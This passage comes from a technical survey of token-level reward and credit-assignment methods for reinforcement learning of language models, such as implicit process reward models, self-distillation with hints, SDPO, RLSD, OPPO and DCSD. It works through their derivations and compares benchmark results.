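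where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers and also serves as the reference. DistRL rescales these advantages, weights each by the token's probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and applies PPO's clipped loss. It adds the result, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual loss on the written tokens, which combines GRPO's outcome advantage with discounted token rewards.

As with iStar, the first gradient step on these alternatives pulls the policy towards the reward model. The pull is gentle because only 1.33 tokens per position pass the threshold on average; these tokens cover 96% of the probability. The extra scores need no further passes through the networks, and peak memory rose by about 2% on the smallest model.

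Each policy gave eight answers to each problem in five mathematics test sets. The method in the first column uses only the verified outcome, while those in the second and fourth add token rewards to GRPO.

| Base model | GRPO | GRPO with DPO rewards | PRIME | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
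| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 37.7 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, adding DPO's token rewards to GRPO lowered its score slightly, and adding the implicit PRM's rewards lowered it more, to 13.3. IPVRM's rewards helped on all four models, though by only 0.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B. The largest model gained 2.8 points, even though IPVRM was hardly better than the implicit PRM at ranking answers with that model.

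DistRL itself adds between 0.1 and 1.4 points. The paper argues that updating tokens the model didn't write helps only when the reward model is reliable, but its results don't clearly support this. On Qwen3-0.6B, DistRL added 1.4 points with the implicit PRM, the weakest of the three reward models, and 0.4 with IPVRM.

The paper tested the one-token scores directly by cutting MATH-500 solutions at random points, taking the five most probable next tokens, and letting the policy finish the answer once from each. Over 2,500 such branches, the correlation between a token's score and the outcome was 0.02. A weak correlation is expected, since one token seldom decides an answer and a single completion is a noisy measure of success. The value of the whole prefix predicted the outcome better, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a successful branch above a failed one) of 0.64, where guessing gives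 0.5. These results give some evidence that IPVRM can tell good prefixes from bad, but almost none that its score for a single token measures what that token contributes.

### Keeping the reward model stable

IPVRM continues to learn during reinforcement learning. With plain updates on Llama-3.2-1B, the reward model's accuracy fell to about chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. The paper attributes this to unbalanced data, because easy problems produce mostly right answers and hard ones mostly wrong answers.

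It made two corrections, both using $\mu(x)$, the share of sampled answers to a problem that are right. The first adds the log-odds of $\mu(x)$ to $\bar{v}_t$ inside the loss, so the log-ratio has to fit only how a prefix differs from the problem's average. The second weights right answers by $1 - \mu(x)$ and wrong ones by $\mu(x)$, which gives both groups equal total weight.

The theory suggests why either correction would help. A log-ratio always starts at zero, but the log-odds of success at the start of a problem are usually not zero. Ignoring the margin, each correction on its own changes the target to

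$$\log \frac{p(s)}{1 - p(s)} - \log \frac{\mu(x)}{1 - \mu(x)},$$

which is zero at the bare prompt, as a log-ratio requires. Using both subtracts the second term twice. If three of four answers are right, the target at the prompt is then −1.1, which should be worse. In the experiment, each correction stabilised training and the combination did best, so the benefit must come partly from something else, such as the greater weight on rare outcomes.

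On Qwen3-0.6B, DistRL without these corrections scored 14.7 with an implicit PRM and 15.4 with IPVRM. Adding them to IPVRM raised the score to 16.7, so about a third of the total improvement came from replacing the reward model and two thirds from balancing its updates. The choice of reference mattered as much as the balancing. The score was 15.2 when the reference was the original fine-tuned model instead of the policy that wrote the answers.

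### Learning correctness instead of success

A prefix's chance of success depends on what the policy writes next, so even a perfect estimate of that chance doesn't show whether the steps so far are correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* raises this objection to sampled completions and changes the target. Its method, LCA, assumes that a solution is right exactly when it contains no mistake. Once a prefix contains a mistake, every longer prefix of the same solution does too.

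As described earlier, LCA combines the predicted error probabilities $p_t$ of the prefixes into one prediction for the whole solution. Taking their maximum seems natural but fails for a familiar reason. The last prefix is the whole solution, so the model can fit every label by scoring that prefix alone. In preliminary tests it did so, and gave meaningless scores to all the others. LCA therefore uses a weighted average:

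$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

For predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the result is 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and approaches 0.50 as $\alpha$ grows. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the model has to score early prefixes sensibly too. A very small $\alpha$ again puts nearly all the weight on a few prefixes.

The paper proves that for a small enough $\alpha$, the expected loss has a unique minimum at the true labels. Implicit PRMs trained with DPO have no such guarantee. The proof requires a limit on how much more common error-free prefixes are in wrong solutions than in right ones, which rules out a correct start that the policy can never finish. The main assumption fails when a solution reaches the right answer by luck after a mistake or corrects itself, although the paper proposes a way to handle self-correction. LCA also located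 errors better than other outcome-trained models.

Like the uniqueness result for cross-entropy, this theorem assumes unlimited data. With only a few sampled solutions per problem, many sets of prefix scores still fit the labels almost equally well, and which set the network learns again depends on how it generalises.

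## Reading token rewards from a model that has been shown the answer

Changing a model's prompt changes the probabilities it gives to tokens, so a log-ratio doesn't need a second set of weights. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a model writes an answer, and then the same model rescores that answer with extra text in its prompt, such as a worked solution, an error message or a critique. Call this text the *hint*, $h$. The reward for a token is the change in its log-probability:

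$$d_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, h)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The hint is available only during training. Scoring an answer takes one extra pass through the model and doesn't require training a reward model or sampling completions. The formula has the same form as the log-ratio reward at $\beta = 1$, with the hinted model in place of $\pi^*$ and the unhinted model as the reference. But the method does not ensure that the hinted model is soft-optimal for the outcome reward.

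### Training a model to match its hinted self

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, built a training method called SDPO on this score. The policy writes several answers to each problem, and a correct one becomes the hint for the failed ones. On programming problems, the hint can also include error messages and failed tests. Training then minimises

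$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, h)\big),$$

with the hinted probabilities held fixed. The gradient uses $d_t$ as the advantage of each token, including likely tokens that the policy did not write. As in iStar, each token gets credit only for its own log-ratio.

The outcome reward affects this loss only by influencing which text becomes the hint. A correct answer serves as its own hint. Language models readily repeat text from their prompts, so most of the answer's tokens should become more probable. For correct answers, SDPO may therefore work much like an ordinary outcome reward.

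On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% after five hours of training and GRPO averaged 66.6%. SDPO was ahead in seven of ten comparisons, but behind in biology with both models tested. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. SDPO still beat GRPO on programming when every token in an answer received the same average score, so part of the gain comes from the extra information in the feedback. Token-level scores improved the result further.

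SDPO depends on how well the model uses hints, and it did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It also needs a scorer that changes slowly. When the scorer was always the current policy, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy on the programming problems was 36.1%, compared with 49.3% when the scorer was a moving average of past policies. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are biased estimates of the advantages for the outcome reward.

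### An assumption in place of an optimum

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, derive the same token reward from the KL-regularised objective. They solve for the reward in terms of the optimal policy $\pi^*$, then replace $\pi^*$, which is unknown, with the model that has seen an expert demonstration. They call this replacement the *In-Context Assumption*. Without it, the derivation shows only that the model that has seen the demonstration is optimal for a reward equal to its own log-ratio, which is true of any policy.

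They tested the assumption on a tool-use task. The base model solved 42% of the examples, and the hinted model solved all of them. The reasoning was also valid in all 50 responses they inspected. The hinted model's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68, about half that of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

The assumption requires high accuracy and a small divergence, but these do not establish it, since many policies could have both. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If a base model succeeds with probability $p$, any policy that always succeeds must have a divergence from it of at least $\log(1/p)$. For an average success rate of 42%, this is at least 0.87. The reported divergence may be a per-token average, or the accuracies may come from greedy decoding.

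### When the score would be valid

There is one case in which comparing token probabilities under two conditions does give the right credit. Let $q_1(v \mid s)$ be the probability that the next token is $v$ among the policy's *successful* continuations of a prefix $s$, and $q_0(v \mid s)$ the same probability among its failures. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q_1(v \mid s)}{q_0(v \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, v)}{P(\text{failure} \mid s, v)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid s)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

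The right side is the odds of success after the token divided by the odds before it. Taking logarithms,

$$\log \frac{q_1(v \mid s)}{q_0(v \mid s)} = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success} \mid s, v) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success} \mid s),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}$ is the log-odds. The score of a token is therefore the change it causes in the log-odds of success.

In the A/B example, 80% of correct responses start with A, as calculated earlier. Half of all responses are wrong, and 10% of all responses are wrong and start with A, so 20% of wrong responses start with A.

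| First token | Share of successes | Share of failures | Log of the ratio | Chance of success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | +1.39 | 0.5 → 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.39 | 0.5 → 0.2 |

The log-odds are zero at 0.5 and 1.39 at 0.8, so the two calculations agree. The identity fails at the final token because a right answer never occurs among the failures, which makes its ratio infinite.

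Most self-distillation methods compare the hinted model with the unhinted one, not with a model of failure. If the hinted model were the policy conditioned on success, a token's score would be the change in the log-*probability* of success. The soft-optimal reward divided by $\beta$ approaches this as $\beta$ goes to zero. *AgentOPSD* (2026) shows that the score approaches the change in log-odds when success is rare, because nearly all unhinted responses are failures. A token that raises the log-odds by 1.39 scores 1.36 if the chance of success before it is 1%, but only 0.47 if that chance is 50%, as it is for A.

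### What a hint rewards instead

The outputs of a model that has read a hint are not distributed like its own successful attempts without the hint. Suppose the hint in the A/B example is a worked solution by method B and, after reading it, the model starts with B 90% of the time. The score for A is then $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$, and the score for B is $\log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59$. Both signs are wrong, because method B works well when the model has a solution to copy but fails four times in five without one.

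Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, work out what the score measures in general. They assume that the hinted and unhinted predictions both come from a single joint distribution over answers and hints. Bayes' rule then gives

$$d_t = \log P(h \mid s_{t+1}) - \log P(h \mid s_t).$$

A token gets a reward for making the text of the hint easier to predict. This reward equals the change in the log-probability of success only if the only information in the hint is that the answer succeeds. In one programming example, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as highly as the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting a tenth of the log-probability that the token has when the prompt contains the same hint but a different problem.

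We can only assume that a model's predictions under different prompts come from one joint distribution, because no training step forces them to be consistent. Even if they do, total token rewards under different hints aren't comparable because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the additive constant in the KL-regularised solution depends on the hint as well as the problem.

### Three checks on the score

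Nguyen and colleagues propose checking three things before using such scores to assign credit: whether the scores track success, whether they depend on feedback written about the answer being scored, and how the training loss uses them.

They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on competition mathematics and tested it on AIME 2025. For each answer, another language model wrote a helpful explanation $h^+$ and a plausible but incorrect one $h^-$. The token score was the difference in log-probability under the two:

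$$d^{\pm}_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t, h^+)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t, h^-)}.$$

This score resembles the ratio in the Bayes identity, with the two explanations in place of success and failure. The method then subtracts the average score over possible next tokens.

#### Does the score track success?

The average token score separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.505 (95% interval 0.483 to 0.524), or 0.474 after a correction for answer length. A language-model judge with the same inputs picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 cases, so the information was available but the token probabilities did not reflect it.

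Nguyen and colleagues argue that scores which fail this test can't be ranking individual tokens correctly. This needs some care, because a raw score could rank every next token correctly and still contain an arbitrary offset at each prefix. Subtracting the average removes the offset. If the hint does not depend on the answer, the total of the centred scores $\tilde{d}_t$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_t \tilde{d}_t,\; R\Big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(d(s_t, v),\, Q^{\pi}(s_t, v) \mid s_t\big)\Big],$$

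where the inner covariance is over next tokens $v$ from the policy. The reward is a constant plus the sum of the true advantages, and the products of scores and advantages from different positions average to zero. If the score ranks tokens by their value at every prefix, each term on the right is at least zero, and right answers must have totals at least as high as wrong ones on average. The experiment averaged over tokens instead of summing, limited extreme scores and used feedback written from the answer, so the argument applies only approximately.

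The hinted model cannot be interpreted as the policy conditioned on success. Conditioning on success would multiply the probability of every correct answer by $1/p$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. But more than 99% of correct answers were less probable under the model given the helpful explanation than under the policy that wrote them.

#### Does the feedback describe the answer being scored?

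A critique of an answer shares wording with it, so a high score may reflect that overlap. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by scoring each answer with feedback written about a different answer to the same problem. Feedback on the answer itself gave an AUC of 0.588. Two kinds of feedback on other answers gave 0.512 and 0.416, and the second rose to 0.587 when they compared only answers to the same problem. Changing the source of the feedback therefore did not produce a reliable score.

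Ichihara and colleagues found that self-distillation could keep much of its benefit when the model was shown a worked solution to a *different* problem, even a corrupted one. Some of what the model learns must therefore be a general change in behaviour, such as a cleaner style of working.

#### What does training do with it?

The team added the token scores to the outcome advantage in five ways, with the same leave-one-out baseline as PRIME. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over four answers per problem.

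| Training signal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 64.2 |
| Plus bounded token score, reduced where the policy is confident | 33.9 |
| Plus bounded token score, with extreme log-ratios clipped | 27.5 |
| Both of these adjustments | 30.0 |
| Plus token score and full KL correction | 24.2 |
| Plus token score and partial KL correction | 25.0 |

Each configuration had only one training run, but the gaps of 30 to 40 points are far too large to come from the choice of test problems. Unfinished answers don't explain the gaps either, since the models completed at least 95.8% of their answers, while the outcome-only model ran out of space on 23.3%. In a separate run, 57 to 71% of the total size of the token advantages fell on the 10% of tokens where the policy was least certain.

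Self-distillation worked much better in biology. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on the biology subset of SciKnowEval, a multi-domain set of science questions, with only the correct answer as the hint. Accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3% without extended reasoning and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it. The AUCs were 0.924 and 0.813, respectively.

They suggest using the AUC to screen scores before training, which is sensible and takes little compute. The evidence that the AUC predicts success in training is still limited, because the two settings differ in model, subject, hint and training method. A high AUC also may not come from the reasoning steps. A model that has been shown the correct answer will give a high probability to the tokens that state it, and in a short response those tokens alone could be enough to separate correct responses from incorrect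 ones.

### Finding the mistake before scoring it

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested token scores at mistakes in answers. One language model marked mistakes in failed solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and the team kept the marks that two other models accepted. They compared the score just after the first mistake with scores after sound sentences in the same solution, scaling the difference by how much scores varied within that solution. A useful score should be clearly negative at the mistake.

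| Hint for Qwen3-1.7B | Logic puzzles | Mathematics, easier | Mathematics, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| Critique by gpt-5.2 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

When the scorer was given a reference solution, its score hardly changed at mistakes and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The score also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones to the same problem, and all twelve confidence intervals for the AUC included chance. A larger scorer with 8 billion parameters did no better.

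Maniparambil and colleagues explain this as a problem of search. Finding a mistake requires comparing the solution with the reference line by line, but a scoring pass only predicts the next token. Writing a critique lets the model make that comparison first, though the quality of the critique then limits how good the score can be. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence close to a marked mistake in 57 to 67% of failed solutions, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in only 18 to 21%. GPT-5.2 was also one of the two models that approved the marks, which may make its critiques look better than they are.

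*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies agents and compares 16 kinds of hint. It finds that observations from the environment and advice about specific mistakes often help more than a correct solution alone.

### Letting the verifier choose the direction

Other methods use the hinted model only to set the size of each token's credit, and use the verified outcome to set its sign. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) developed one such method, RLSD, in *Self-Distilled RLVR* after finding two problems with plain self-distillation. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, and the trained model began to mention a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt.

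They attribute this to information that the unhinted policy can never have. At best, the policy can match the average of the hinted predictions over possible hints, and the remaining loss keeps pushing it towards the details of particular hints. Nguyen and colleagues show that such a gap need not be harmful in itself. For example, hints might differ only in which of two equally good wordings they favour.

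RLSD multiplies the outcome advantage $A$ of an answer by a weight for each token:

$$w_t = \exp\big(\operatorname{sign}(A)\, d_t\big), \quad \text{clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2}.$$

Tokens that the hint supports get more credit in a right answer and less blame in a wrong one. With only the final answer as the hint, RLSD averaged 56.2% on five image-reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.7% for SDPO and 52.5% for plain self-distillation. The gain is surprisingly large given that, under the stated settings, the weights change a token's credit by at most 10% at the start and have no effect after the first 50 of 200 steps.

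*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bayes identity more directly. It starts from the log-odds of the policy's success rate on a problem, adds each token's score, and converts the running total back into a probability $V_t$. The change $V_{t+1} - V_t$ estimates the ordinary advantage. The method approximates the success-conditioned policy with the model that has the answer in its prompt, and the failure-conditioned policy with the model that doesn't.

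The second approximation is poor when success is common. In the A/B example, even with a perfect success-conditioned model, it would put the chance of success after A at 0.62 instead of 0.80. Multiplying the previous probability by $e^{d_t}$ would give the exact value, $0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$, without any model of failure. But with an imperfect scorer, the product could exceed 1, while the log-odds version always gives a valid probability.

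OPPO keeps only the size of the estimated advantage and takes the sign from the outcome. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over 16 sampling runs.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 46.4 |
| SDPO | 74.6 | 48.2 |
| OPPO, scored by the policy itself | 76.0 | 49.5 |
| OPPO, scored by a 32-billion-parameter model | 77.4 | 51.3 |
| OPPO, policy as scorer, sign from the score | 71.8 | 43.0 |
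| OPPO, policy as scorer, without running probability or clipping | 73.6 | 46.5 |

Without the verified sign, OPPO did worse than GRPO, and its training reward began to fall after about 150 steps. Without the running probability and clipping, the scores added almost nothing to GRPO on AIME. Most of the gain therefore depends on how OPPO processes the score, which fits the other evidence that the raw score is weak.

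When a wrong answer contains a good step, RLSD penalises that step less than a neutral token, while OPPO penalises it more. Suppose a response starts with A and then fails, and the hinted model is again a perfect success-conditioned one. RLSD multiplies the penalty on A by 0.8, compared with 1 for a token that the hint does not affect. Before normalising the advantages, OPPO gives the unaffected token no penalty but gives A a penalty of about 0.12, because A raised the estimated chance of success from 0.50 to 0.62. Both papers report gains, so benchmark improvements alone are poor evidence that either method assigns credit correctly.

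Training with a bad token score can still fail when the verified outcome sets the sign of each update. In three of the five configurations that failed on AIME 2025, Nguyen and colleagues prevented the token score from reversing the sign of the outcome advantage, but the score could still change the size of an update far more than RLSD's narrow limits allow. Like PRIME, anchored methods learn nothing from problems on which every sampled answer fails.

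Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Teacher?*, try to recover the correct sign for individual steps. Their method, DCSD, asks the policy for a final answer after each step and measures how strongly its probabilities favour the correct answer over rival ones. If a step changes this preference by a large amount, the direction of the change sets the sign of the step's credit. Otherwise, the verified outcome sets it. This estimates the change in log-odds directly instead of relying on a hinted model to reproduce it. DCSD scored better overall than GRPO, RLSD and plain self-distillation across 11 benchmarks. However, it measures the answer that the policy would give if it stopped at that point, and this answer may be wrong halfway through a solution that is going well.
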